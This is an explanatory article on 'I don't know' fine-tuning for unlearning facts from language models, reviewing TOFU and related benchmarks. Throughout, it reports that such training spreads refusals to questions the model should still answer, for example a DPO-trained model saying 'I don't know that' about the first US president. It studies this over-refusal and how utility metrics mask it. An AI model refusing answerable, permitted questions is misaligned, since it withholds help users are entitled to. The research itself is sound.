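# How "I don't know" training for unlearning spreads to questions a model should still answer

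## How a model is taught to say "I don't know" about chosen facts

Machine unlearning alters a trained model so that it stops reproducing chosen parts of its training data but otherwise behaves the same. For a large language model, the chosen part might be one person's biography or the text of one novel. The cleanest approach in principle is to retrain the model from scratch without that material, but Qiu, Tan and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) that this costs too much to be practical for large models. Most methods instead fine-tune the finished model, which means continuing its training briefly on a small set of purpose-built examples.

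One unlearning method trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the chosen facts. The method is simple and the replies read well, but the model often starts to decline questions about other people or general facts that it used to answer correctly.

The demand for unlearning comes mostly from privacy and copyright concerns. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act, which let people ask for their data to be deleted. It also gives the Harry Potter novels as an example of text that a model could reproduce in breach of copyright. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical privacy request as coming from a private individual who is mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. Such a request covers a handful of facts, and the developer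 wants everything else in the model to stay unchanged.

Fine-tuning for this purpose uses two collections of questions and answers. The forget set holds those the model should stop answering, and the retain set holds those it should go on answering. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, write the usual training objective as a sum:

L = L(forget) + λ · L(retain)

Training adjusts the model's weights to make L small. The second term, the retain loss, protects the answers on the retain set, and λ sets how much this term counts.

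### Why a refusal

The forget term can also use suppression methods, which lower the probability of the old answer without training a refusal or any other specific reply. The most basic one, gradient ascent, raises the ordinary training loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishable Deletion* that its weakness is that nothing in the objective constrains where the probability goes after it leaves the old answer. Zhang and colleagues add that the training pressure does not weaken once the answer is gone, so the model keeps changing until it produces gibberish. One reply that Maini and colleagues print starts as a sentence about a book series and ends in "running running running".

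Models unlearned with other methods can give false or garbled answers. Gu and colleagues asked unlearned models about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of severe cardiovascular risks. A model unlearned with RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal representation of forget-set text, made up a description of the drug. A model unlearned with negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler variant of gradient ascent, repeated odd tokens.

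Even a model that has never seen the forget set can invent answers about it, so invention is not just a defect of particular unlearning methods. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues examined such a model, which unlearning traditionally tries to imitate. GPT-4o judged its replies to 74% of the forget-set questions to be hallucinations, meaning direct answers that contradict the facts. When asked about the parents of a fictional author, for example, the model described a civil engineer as a "renowned makeup artist". Yuan and colleagues argue that this is a poor result for someone who has asked a model to forget them, because other people may believe and repeat the false answer, and the person may then have to disclose the truth to correct it. A model that says it doesn't know the answer avoids this problem.

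There are two objections to refusal as a goal. Zhang and colleagues hold that an unlearned model should be indistinguishable from one that never saw the data, and a model that answers "I don't know" to everything in the forget set fails that standard. Whether this matters depends on what unlearning is for, and for a privacy request the case for refusal seems stronger. The second objection, that refusal is weak evidence that the knowledge has gone, is harder to dismiss. Gu and colleagues found that a refusal-trained model could decline most open questions on hazardous biology and still pick the right answers in a multiple-choice test on the same material.

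### The TOFU benchmark

Much of the evidence on refusal training comes from TOFU, the "Task of Fictitious Unlearning" that Maini and colleagues built. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 200 fictional authors, starting from attributes such as birthplace, year of birth, genre, awards and parents' occupations. Each author has 20 question-answer pairs, for 4,000 in all. They instructed GPT-4 to put the author's full name in the questions, so questions about different authors often differ in little more than the name.

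The authors are invented, so they can't be in any model's pretraining data. The experimenters first teach the facts by fine-tuning and then try to remove some of them. On a sample of the 4,000 pairs, fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's ROUGE-L score from 0.36 to 0.98. ROUGE-L measures the share of words in the reference answer that appear, in order, in the model's reply.

The task comes in three sizes, in which the model must forget 2, 10 or 20 authors, or 1%, 5% and 10% of the data. Papers call these forget01, forget05 and forget10. Four sets of questions then test the result, at growing distance from the target:

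- the forget set itself;
- the retain set, about the other invented authors;
- Real Authors, about writers who exist;
- World Facts, such as where to find the Eiffel Tower.

TOFU's retain set consists entirely of what Yuan and colleagues call a neighbour set: questions that resemble the forget set but are not targets.

Maini and colleagues combine the results on the last three sets into one score, model utility. For each set they measure the probability of the correct answer, ROUGE-L, and a "truth ratio" that compares the probability of a correct answer with that of similar wrong ones. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so a single very low number reduces it sharply. Eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.71 but a harmonic mean of 0.08. A separate score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's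 truth ratios on the forget set with those of a model trained without that set.

TOFU remains widely used. *K-Bench* (2026) lists it as one of three benchmarks that dominate the evaluation of unlearning, and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) runs it on a Llama 3.2 model. TOFU tests models on the same questions it trains them on, which is a known weakness, so Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) switched to paraphrased questions for their own comparisons in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared toolkit that now maintains TOFU. TOFU also suits refusal training, unlike its two main rivals, MUSE and WMDP. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) notes that refusal-style outputs apply only to question-answer data, and it treats only TOFU, of the three, as such a dataset.

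### The objectives

Here q is a question, a is its stored answer, and r is a refusal target, the reply that the model should learn to give instead. The basic quantity is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which is the average negative log probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the desired reply, given the question and the reply's earlier tokens. This loss is written ℓ(q, a) when the desired reply is a. It is near zero when the model already produces the reply with confidence.

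The "I don't know" objective of Maini and colleagues applies this loss twice:

L(IDK) = average of ℓ(q, a) over the retain set + average of ℓ(q, r) over the forget set

In the forget set, only the answers change. Each r is one of 100 refusal wordings, such as "I'm not sure." and "That's a mystery to me as well." The two terms have equal weight, and neither directly lowers the probability of the old answer. The method is ordinary supervised training on relabelled data. Maini and colleagues call it "Preference Optimization", but "IDK fine-tuning" is a clearer name.

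The retain set is far larger than the forget set, and going through all of it would defeat the purpose of a cheap method. Maini and colleagues therefore draw one random retain example for each forget example, and they train for five passes over the forget set. This caps how much of the retain set the model revisits:

| Task | Forget questions | Retain questions | Retain examples drawn in five passes (at most) |
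|---|---|---|---|
| forget01 | 40 | 3,960 | 200 |
| forget05 | 200 | 3,800 | 1,000 |
| forget10 | 400 | 3,600 | 2,000 |

On the smallest task, at least 95% of the retained questions never appear during unlearning, so any protection they get must carry over from the few that do.

The preference variant uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training on pairs of better and worse replies. The refusal is the better reply and the old answer is the worse one. Write p for the model in training and p₀ for a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning. In the form that Zhang and colleagues give, the loss is

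L(DPO) = −(1/β) · average of log σ( β · log[p(r|q) / p₀(r|q)] − β · log[p(a|q) / p₀(a|q)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a positive constant. The first logarithm measures how much likelier the refusal has become since the start, and the second does the same for the old answer. The loss falls as the gap between them widens, so DPO pushes the refusal up and the old answer down together, and the push weakens as the gap grows. NPO is the same idea without the refusal. Maini and colleagues tried DPO and found it unstable, but later studies run it routinely alongside a retain loss.

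Two retain losses are standard. Gradient descent (GD), the first term of the IDK objective, is ordinary training on the stored answers. The other loss uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. At each position in a retained answer, it compares the new model's probabilities for every possible next token with the original model's and penalises any difference. It therefore helps preserve all of the original model's predictions at that position, not only the stored answer that GD trains on. Papers name their methods after the combination of losses, as in IDK+GD, DPO+GD and DPO+KL. Maini and colleagues measure the KL divergence from the original model to the new one, whereas Yuan and colleagues measure it from the new model to the original.

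### One training step

For example, suppose the forget set contains "What are the occupations of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents?" and the retain set contains "How many novels has Yevgeny Grimkov published?" Both TOFU questions appear in the paper by Yuan and colleagues.

For the forget question, the training program replaces the stored answer (her father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed) with a randomly chosen refusal target, such as "I'm not sure." For the retain question, it keeps the stored answer, that Grimkov has published nine novels. The model then assigns a probability to each token of each target.

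At this point the model has learned both biographies thoroughly, so the two losses are very unequal. If it gives the first token of the refusal a probability of 0.001 and the first token of the Grimkov answer a probability of 0.99, the losses on those tokens are about 6.9 and 0.01. The gradient of each loss with respect to the model's score for its own token has a size of one minus the token's probability, so the refusal's gradient is about a hundred times larger. With KL in place of GD, the retain loss has zero gradient on the first step, because the new model and the original are still identical.

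The program then adds the two gradients and updates the weights, which the model uses to answer every question. A change that makes "I'm not sure" more likely after a question about Hsiao's parents can easily make it more likely after a question about Grimkov's novels, since both are short biographical questions about a named author. The retain loss rises only once this has begun to happen, and it measures the damage only on the examples the program draws. Maini and colleagues point out that machine learning is designed to generalise, whereas unlearning requires changing how the model treats one author without changing how it treats any other. They note that unlearning invented biographies can cause a model to get questions about Barack Obama wrong.

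### What counts as over-abstention

A model over-abstains when it refuses a question that it could answer before unlearning and that its developer still wants it to answer. Zhang and colleagues call this "excessive ignorance", and Yuan and colleagues call such models "overly ignorant". The model in the example over-abstains if it replies "I'm not sure" to a question about Grimkov's novels.

Giving a wrong answer is a different failure from refusing a question the model should answer. When Yuan and colleagues tested one NPO-trained model, it answered that Grimkov had published five novels, which damages a retained fact without a refusal. Some refusals are also correct. Declining to discuss Hsiao's parents is the intended result of the training, and declining a question that the model could never answer is good behaviour. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of fine-tuning and factual accuracy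 outside unlearning, tests for this distinction with pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions, some of which rest on false premises or invented concepts. The training recipe that led to refusals on the most unanswerable questions also had the lowest precision, meaning that a larger share of its refusals were on answerable questions.

Common scores blur these distinctions. The reply "Yevgeny Grimkov has published five novels till date" matches seven of the eight words in the reference answer, so ROUGE-L gives it 0.88 although the fact is wrong. "I'm not sure" gets zero, and so would gibberish. The probability score can stay high even when the model refuses, because it measures the probability of each token in the stored answer given the correct earlier tokens. If the first token of a twelve-token answer has a probability of 0.05, because the model now favours a refusal there, and the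 other eleven have 0.99, the length-adjusted probability is still about 0.77, even though the model's actual reply is a refusal. A fall in model utility can therefore come from refusals, errors or broken text. Telling them apart requires a refusal rate, which is the share of replies to a given set of questions that are refusals, and a record of which of those questions the model answered correctly before unlearning.

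## How refusals spread among invented authors

TOFU's baseline runs showed that IDK fine-tuning makes a model lose answers it should keep. Maini and colleagues applied unlearning to two models, Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5, for five epochs (passes over the forget set) and plotted model utility against forget quality during training. Utility barely changed on the 1% task, but it fell steeply on the 5% and 10% tasks with every method they tried. IDK fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B followed what they call a "zig-zag" path, in which utility dropped sharply while forget quality rose, then partly recovered while forget quality decayed.

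Maini and colleagues suspect that the forget loss and the retain loss balance each other unstably. That fits how the retain loss works, because it has little effect until the model refuses retained questions too, and then training begins to restore the answers. Gradient ascent with a retain loss followed a similar path, so the zig-zag isn't unique to refusal training.

### Results by question set

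Model utility combines nine scores, so the zig-zag doesn't show which questions the model stopped answering. Yuan and colleagues ran IDK+GD and DPO+GD on Llama-2-7B-chat, also for five epochs, and scored each question set separately on up to 300 questions. The table gives their results at the end of training, with ROUGE-L in every column except the last.

| Method and task | Forget set | Retain set | Real Authors | World Facts | Probability of retained answers |
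|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDK+GD, 1% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| IDK+GD, 5% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| IDK+GD, 10% | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| DPO+GD, 1% | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| DPO+GD, 5% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| DPO+GD, 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

After IDK+GD training on the 5% task, the model answered almost nothing. Its ROUGE-L was as low for the 190 authors it should remember as for the 10 it should forget, and its scores for real writers and general facts were no better. During training, the retain score fell at almost the same rate as the forget score. Yuan and colleagues also used a separate language model to check whether each reply followed from the stored answer, and only 0.33% of replies to retained questions passed.

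Suppression methods damage distant questions much less. When Maini and colleagues unlearned 5% of the authors with gradient ascent and a retain loss, ROUGE-L dropped sharply on the retain set, less on Real Authors and hardly at all on World Facts. Yuan and colleagues found the same ordering for NPO+GD, which scored 0.53 on the retain set but above 0.9 on the other two. Refusals probably spread further because "I'm not sure" is a grammatical reply to any question, whereas suppression makes particular names and titles less likely. TOFU's retain loss also does little to protect distant questions, because its examples are all about invented authors rather than real-world facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

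The evidence suggests that the ROUGE-L scores near zero come from refusals rather than gibberish. Yuan and colleagues measure "token entropy", which is near 1 when a reply repeats few tokens and near 0 when it repeats one token over and over. On the retain set of the 5% task, IDK+GD scored 0.95 and DPO+GD scored 1.00, while gradient ascent with the same retain loss scored 0.01. The printed replies from the 10% task are clearer evidence. When asked to name a romance author from Kingston, Jamaica, whom the model should remember, the IDK+GD model replied "That's a mystery to me as well" and the DPO+GD model replied "I'm not sure." Both refusals use wording from the training data.

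Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model refuses most retained questions, but they infer this from ROUGE-L scores and don't count refusals. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) counts refusals for a different method and questions about real events, and finds them in 3.4% of 4,000 replies to neighbouring questions.

### How the size of the forget set matters

The damage is far smaller on the 1% task than on the 5% task. With IDK+GD, the average ROUGE-L on the retain set was 0.47, and 52% of the replies passed the check against the stored answer. These figures are consistent with a model that refuses about half of the retained questions and answers the rest much as before. Scores on Real Authors and World Facts dropped little, so on the 1% task the refusals were mostly limited to questions about the invented authors.

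DPO+GD appears to do much less damage on the 1% task, with a retain score of 0.89, but it also unlearned less. Its score on the forget set was still 0.36, against 0.01 for IDK+GD. On the larger tasks, DPO+GD did stop the model from giving the answers it was meant to forget, along with nearly all the answers it was meant to retain.

The number of training updates grows with the size of the forget set. Yuan and colleagues process 32 forget examples per update and always train for five epochs, or about 6 updates on the 1% task, 31 on the 5% task and 62 on the 10% task. The 1% model may have kept more answers simply because its training was so short. Separating the effect of training length from that of forget-set size would take runs that hold the number of updates fixed while the forget set grows.

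The extra updates may also explain why IDK+GD unexpectedly did slightly better on the 10% task than on the 5% task, with a retain score of 0.14 instead of 0.01. This looks like the second half of the zig-zag, in which the retain loss restores some answers after the refusals have spread. The recovery is strongest on the invented authors, the only subject of the retain examples, while Real Authors and World Facts stayed at 0.02 and 0.03. DPO+GD showed no such recovery on the retain set. The tables don't report variation across repeated runs, so some of the difference between the two IDK+GD models could be chance.

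Yuan and colleagues also tested several 1% requests, one after another, on the same model. IDK+GD was their only baseline whose utility never fell to nearly zero. Several small requests in succession can evidently do less harm than one larger request.

Limiting how much of the model training can alter also helps, but it can weaken forgetting. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. On the 5% task, IDK+GD had a utility of 0.75 with LoRA, compared with zero under full fine-tuning. But "forget efficacy", which is one minus the average score on the forget set, fell from 0.80 to 0.26, so the model was still answering many of the questions it should have refused. On the 10% task, LoRA produced substantial forgetting (0.71), but utility dropped to 0.43. DPO+GD balanced utility and forgetting better on the 5% task, with a utility of 0.70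 and a forget efficacy of 0.55. In these runs, part of the apparent protection comes from the model refusing less overall.

The collapse can be avoided at these sizes, even with full fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues' retain loss, which also discourages refusals, kept the retain score at 0.71 or higher on all three tasks. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* reports a utility of 0.74 for the same method on the 10% task, almost exactly the original figure.

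### The baselines in the NPO paper

Zhang and colleagues compared NPO with IDK fine-tuning and DPO on the same three tasks. They trained for ten epochs instead of five and averaged their main results over five seeds. They report that models trained with IDK fine-tuning or DPO tend to answer commonsense questions with "I don't know".

The sample replies suggest that DPO has the worse problem. When asked who the first president of the United States was, the model trained with DPO and a retain loss replied "I don't know that." The IDK model, trained with the same retain loss, named George Washington. When asked what kind of books the retained author Jaime Vasquez writes, the IDK model correctly named true crime. The DPO model didn't refuse, but it failed to name the genre and instead described gripping narratives about the human psyche.

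These replies would fit the IDK model recovering over the longer training, as in the zig-zag, but a few examples can't establish that, and the general statement about excessive ignorance covers both IDK and DPO. The paper reports results for each question set as curves of ROUGE-L, probability and truth ratio, and does not count refusals.

### Why the probability score stays high

On the 5% task, IDK+GD reduced the ROUGE-L retain score to 0.01, but the probability of the retained answers was still 0.74. The two measures can differ this much because a refusal only needs to be more likely than the answer at the first token.

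Suppose the stored answer to a retained question has 30 tokens. After unlearning, the model gives the answer's first token a probability of 0.45 and the first token of a refusal 0.55. Every later token of the stored answer still has a probability near 1, given the correct tokens before it. TOFU generates replies by greedy decoding, which always selects the most likely next token, so the model gives the refusal and its ROUGE-L score is about zero.

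The probability score involves no such choice. The product of the stored answer's token probabilities is about 0.45, and TOFU adjusts it for length by taking the 30th root:

0.45^(1/30) ≈ 0.97

The model refuses the question every time and scores 0.97 out of 1. The table shows how little the score changes as the refusal gets stronger. It also includes the plain average of the 30 token probabilities, the formula Yuan and colleagues print in place of TOFU's root.

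| Probability of the answer's first token | Greedy reply | TOFU's score | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Answer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.55 | Answer | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.45 | Refusal | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | Refusal | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 0.001 | Refusal | 0.79 | 0.97 |

Between the second and third rows, the reply changes completely, but the scores change by only about 0.01. Most of the 100 refusal wordings in TOFU begin with "I", which makes this switch easier by concentrating the probability of refusing on a single opening token.

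Yuan and colleagues write that refusal training has little effect on the probability of the original answers. That holds on the 1% task, where they found a score of 0.94 for IDK+GD, but it is too strong for the 5% task, where the score was 0.74. If they used the plain average, later tokens in the answers must also have become less likely, because a 30-token answer that lost probability only at the first token would still score at least 29/30, or 0.97. If they used TOFU's root, a first-token probability of about 0.0001 would be enough to explain the drop. In both cases, the stored answers remain far more available to the model than its replies suggest.

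The same gap appears on the forget set. After IDK+GD on the 10% task, the model's responses had a ROUGE-L of 0.01 against the original answers, but the model still gave those answers a probability of 0.74. Training had taught it to begin with a refusal, but once an original answer was started, most of the rest was still likely.

Other parts of the TOFU evaluation are just as insensitive to refusals. On Real Authors and World Facts, the probability score compares the correct answer with a list of wrong ones, none of which is a refusal. When IDK+GD went from the 1% task to the 5% task, ROUGE-L on Real Authors fell from 0.87 to 0.01, but the probability score fell only from 0.47 to 0.45. The truth ratio also compares right and wrong answers. On the retain set it fell from 0.46 to 0.40, while ROUGE-L fell from 0.47 to 0.01. Maini and colleagues warn that without ROUGE-L, an evaluator would miss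 replies that deteriorate while the correct answer stays probable. Of the nine numbers in model utility, only the three ROUGE-L scores respond strongly to refusals.

### Why model utility can fall to zero

Those three scores can still dominate the total, because model utility is a harmonic mean. For n scores x₁ to xₙ, the harmonic mean is

H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

A score close to zero has a very large reciprocal, so H cannot exceed n times the lowest score, and a score of exactly zero makes H zero.

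Yuan and colleagues use a longer version with eighteen numbers, six for each of the three question sets outside the forget set. IDK+GD has a utility of 0.0000 on the 5% task and 0.0576 on the 10% task, but the ordinary averages of the same eighteen numbers are 0.34 and 0.38, so the two models are about equally poor. The lowest score on the 10% task is 0.01, the share of Real Authors replies that passed the factual check. It accounts for almost a third of the denominator, and if it had been zero, utility would have been zero too.

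Very different models can have a utility of zero. On the 5% task, the DPO+GD model had a utility of 0.0000. It refused nearly every question about an author but still answered about a quarter of the World Facts questions. Gradient ascent with a KL retain loss also gave a utility of 0.0000, but it left the model unable to write sentences.

The combined utility score can also hide how often a model refuses questions it should still answer. On the 1% task, IDK+GD has a utility of 0.67, between NPO+GD (0.64) and DPO+GD (0.76), even though about half of its replies to retained questions fail the factual check. Its ROUGE-L score of 0.47 on the retain set does little to lower its utility because several of the other scores are about as low in healthy models. DPO+GD, for example, has a truth-ratio score of 0.46 on the same set.

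### Reasoning models

Later work has moved TOFU to reasoning models, which write out a chain of intermediate steps before the final answer. Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, added such reasoning to all 4,000 TOFU questions and taught the result to a distilled 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A refusal now has two places to go, and they compared three ways of writing it:

- Answer IDK replaces only the final answer with a refusal and leaves the reasoning out of the loss.
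- Direct IDK replaces both the reasoning and the answer with short refusals.
- Reasoned IDK supplies new reasoning that considers the question, grows uncertain and ends in a refusal.

On the 1% task, Reasoned IDK had the best overall score, at 0.60, followed by Answer IDK at 0.56 and Direct IDK at 0.48. Each figure is the average of model utility, forgetting in the answers and forgetting in the reasoning. On utility alone, the order is reversed:

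| Refusal style | Utility (1%, 5%, 10%) | Forgetting in answers (1%, 5%, 10%) | Epoch reported (1%, 5%, 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned IDK | 0.60, 0.61, 0.63 | 0.68, 0.50, 0.39 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Answer IDK | 0.68, 0.64, 0.73 | 0.92, 0.77, 0.26 | 4, 5, 2 |
| Direct IDK | 0.69, 0.69, 0.71 | 0.34, 0.28, 0.25 | 4, 5, 2 |

None of these models shows the collapse that Yuan and colleagues found, but the experiment could not have shown one, because Yoon and colleagues trained for at most five epochs and reported the last one with utility of at least 0.6. A model that lost most of its retained answers in the next epoch would appear in the table as it was before the loss. Yoon and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the 5% and 10% tasks.

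The number of epochs each style lasted is more informative than its utility. Reasoned IDK dropped below the threshold after two epochs on the 1% task and after one on the 10% task, so it did damage sooner than the other styles. On the 10% task, training had to stop within two epochs for all three styles, when they had achieved little forgetting. Answer IDK had a utility of 0.73 on that task, but its forgetting score of 0.26 means the model still answered much of what it should have refused.

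Yoon and colleagues don't give separate scores for the retain set after unlearning. Their version of utility is the harmonic mean of twelve numbers, four for each question set. All twelve depend on the text the model generates, so a high probability score can't offset refusals. But a utility of 0.60 guarantees only that each number is at least 0.11. That rules out near-total refusal of retained questions, but the model could still refuse many of them.

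### Other languages

The best recent result for refusal training on TOFU comes from the smallest task, forgetting 1% of the invented authors. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated the benchmark into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish and used DPO with a retain loss to train Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on this task. They scored each reply by whether it matched the meaning of the stored answer and repeated the unlearning with five random choices of authors.

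The researchers taught Qwen the biographies in English, then trained it to unlearn them in English. Its score on the forgotten authors fell from 93 to about 3 out of 100. They describe the changes on the retain set as very small and without a consistent pattern. The score depends on the generated reply, so widespread refusals on the retain set would have lowered it, but a few refusals could have occurred without changing the average much.

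Unlearning authors in one language did reduce correct answers about them in another. After learning the biographies in Turkish, Qwen scored 99 on Turkish questions about the authors it would later have to forget. Unlearning those authors in English lowered this score by 55 points, even though the model could answer only 11% of the same questions in English beforehand. For a model that had learned the biographies in German, English unlearning lowered the score by 41 points from 90. This transfer is desirable because the model should stop giving these facts, but the scores don't distinguish refusals from wrong answers.

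The small effect on retained authors agrees with the 1% run of DPO+GD by Yuan and colleagues, which had a retain score of 0.89. Xiang and colleagues achieved much more complete forgetting at 1%, so the good retention in the earlier run may not have depended on weak unlearning. But Xiang and colleagues tested only the 1% task, and Yuan and colleagues saw DPO's near-total collapse at 5% and 10%.

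## How refusals spread to real people, events and reworded questions

A model learns about TOFU's fictional authors from one small fine-tuning set, but it learns facts about real people during pretraining, from many documents and in many wordings. Four studies have tried refusal training on such facts. Three of them found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stopped answering a large share of the questions it should still have answered. The fourth used a different loss and found refusals in only a few percent of replies, but it tested the model on questions that were also used in training.

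### Twenty people to forget

After their TOFU runs, Yuan and colleagues ran an experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. They chose people from a list in *Learning to Refuse* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) of individuals the model knows well, with 20 questions about each. One of the people to forget was the film director Dario Argento, and one question about him was what his nationality is.

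The experiment used questions about 60 people in three groups of 20. The model learned to refuse questions about the first group, and the retain loss protected its answers about the second. The third group appeared only in the test, so nothing in training directly protected the model's answers about them. For each baseline method, Yuan and colleagues tried two training lengths and three learning rates and reported the best result, so one badly chosen setting is unlikely to explain the scores.

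| Method | Utility on held-out people | Forget efficacy | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.6145 | 0.304 | 0.511 | 0.638 | 0.755 |
| IDK+GD | 0.0000 | 0.821 | 0.248 | 0.625 | 0.745 |
| DPO+GD | 0.0000 | 0.857 | 0.086 | 0.622 | 0.725 |
| DPO+KL | 0.0000 | 0.862 | 0.080 | 0.620 | 0.722 |

All three refusal methods scored zero utility on the held-out people because of the factual check, one of the six scores that make up utility here. Before unlearning, 63% of the 400 replies about them passed this check, and after IDK+GD none did. If a single reply had passed, utility would have been about 0.005.

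The other five numbers help show what the model wrote instead of the answers when its utility was zero. After IDK+GD, ROUGE-L was 0.0015, so the replies shared almost no words with the reference answers. Token entropy was 1.00, which rules out the repeated tokens that gradient ascent often produces. Yuan and colleagues did not count refusals, but they conclude that the replies were mostly refusal templates, and these scores support that conclusion.

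The average probability of the tokens in the reference answers was 0.34 before unlearning and 0.36 afterwards, so the zero does not show that the model lost its knowledge of these people. As on TOFU, the model began with a refusal even though most of the stored answer was still likely once the answer had begun.

### Trivia, exams and arithmetic

IDK+GD halved the score on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions that the model answers in its own words, but barely changed the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. MMLU is poor at detecting refusals because, as *Unlearning That Lasts* points out, its scoring takes the most likely of the listed options as the model's answer, so a model that would refuse a question in conversation can still be marked correct.

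The answer format can't be the whole explanation, because GSM8K also requires written answers and its score hardly changed. GSM8K's school-level maths problems look nothing like a question about a film director's nationality. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the TriviaQA score fell because its short factual questions resemble the forget set.

A lower TriviaQA score is weak evidence of refusals on its own, since suppression methods scored even lower. NPO+GD scored 0.000 and gradient ascent with the same retain loss scored 0.074. The opposite happened on TOFU, where suppression harmed answers to questions far from the forget set much less than refusal training did. But NPO+GD had a ROUGE-L of 0.54 on the held-out people, so its replies there at least resembled answers.

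The damage spread less when the model was trained with LoRA. IDK+GD scored 0.463 on TriviaQA, and a control model that had only the retain training, with no refusals, scored 0.483, so the refusals themselves lowered the score by only 0.02. But utility on the held-out people was still 0.0000, compared with 0.482 for the control. The LoRA model had evidently learned to refuse questions about people in general, including those outside the forget set.

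### New questions about retained people

Those people came from RETURN, a dataset that Liu and colleagues built. They collected 2,492 people with Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered at least 80% of the questions correctly for 466 people, whom the researchers call deeply memorised. These people tended to be better known, with almost twice the average Wikipedia page views of the rest.

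They assigned a tenth of the 466 people, about 47, to the forget set and the other 419 or so to the retain set. They set aside half of each person's questions for training and half for testing. The test uses new questions about people who may have appeared in training, whereas Yuan and colleagues test on people who never did. They ran IDK fine-tuning, which the paper calls "relabeled gradient descent" (RGD), for five epochs.

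The retain score is the percentage of the original model's accuracy on retained people that the model keeps after unlearning, and the forget score is the percentage of its original accuracy on forgotten people that it loses.

| Retain loss | IDK: forget score | IDK: retain score | DPO: forget score | DPO: retain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.46 | 3.16 | 25.25 | 72.47 |
| GD | 89.65 | 60.58 | 32.07 | 81.37 |
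| KL | 96.21 | 52.01 | 22.47 | 87.44 |

Without a retain loss, IDK fine-tuning destroyed nearly all the model's accuracy on both groups. Adding either retain loss restored more than half of the accuracy on the retained people, with little effect on forgetting, but their accuracy was still about 39% below its original level with GD and 48% below with KL. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to the model refusing questions it should answer, because a bare "I don't know" doesn't indicate whose information to protect.

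A language model compares each reply with the reference answer and labels it "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". Liu and colleagues count the first two as correct, accepting neutral replies because a partly correct answer often gets that label. But a refusal doesn't contradict anything about the person either, so strictly speaking it is neutral, and this rule would count it as correct.

The first row of the table suggests that the scorer rarely marked refusals as correct. A model trained only to refuse should refuse almost everything, and it kept just 3% of its accuracy on retained people, so the scorer must have labelled nearly all of those refusals as contradictions. Some refusals may still have passed as correct in the other rows, but they probably raised the IDK retain scores by no more than a few points.

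The rule seems to distort the DPO results more. Without a retain loss, DPO reduced average accuracy on five general language tasks from 62% to 37%, yet its retain score was 72. A model with that much damage is unlikely to have kept nearly three-quarters of its biographical knowledge. It more likely gave vague or garbled replies that counted as neutral. With a retain loss, DPO barely reduced accuracy on the general tasks, but it reduced accuracy on the people it was trained to forget by less than a third, so its high retain scores don't show that it kept refusals from spreading.

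The lenient rule also affects who counts as deeply memorised. Yuan and colleagues chose people from this list but accepted only answers judged as entailment. Under that stricter rule, the original model correctly answered only 63% of questions about their held-out group.

### A smaller forget set did more harm

Liu and colleagues also varied the size of the forget set, using IDK fine-tuning with a KL retain loss.

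| Share of people to forget | Number of people (approx.) | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 96.67 | 22.89 |
| 5% | 23 | 86.87 | 26.19 |
| 10% | 47 | 96.21 | 52.01 |
| 20% | 93 | 43.02 | 75.08 |

The 1% task did the least harm on TOFU but the most here. After training to refuse questions about five people, the model lost more than three-quarters of its accuracy on questions about the other 461. Liu and colleagues attribute this to their training budget. As on TOFU, they used one retain example for each forget example, so the smallest run had about 250 retain examples in total and the largest about 4,700.

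A rule that both benchmarks share can't explain the difference between them. One possible reason is the KL loss, whose gradient starts at zero. At the batch size Liu and colleagues used, the 1% run had at most about ten updates, which left little time for the retain loss to repair the damage. Another possible reason is that TOFU models have just been fine-tuned on the exact wording of every answer. The first token of each answer is therefore close to certain, which makes it harder for a refusal to replace the answer than in a model that could phrase the same fact in several ways.

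The 20% run has the best retain score but the weakest forgetting. The model kept more than half of its accuracy on the people it was supposed to forget, so its retain score is high partly because it refuses less often overall.

### The neighbours of one famous person

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, tested refusal training with no retain loss. Their benchmark covers 200 famous people and supplies only the name of the person to forget, because a developer may not have the original training text. In the method they call rejection tuning, the model writes questions about the person, and the researchers replace its answers with "I do not know the answer." They unlearned one person at a time and averaged the results over 100 people.

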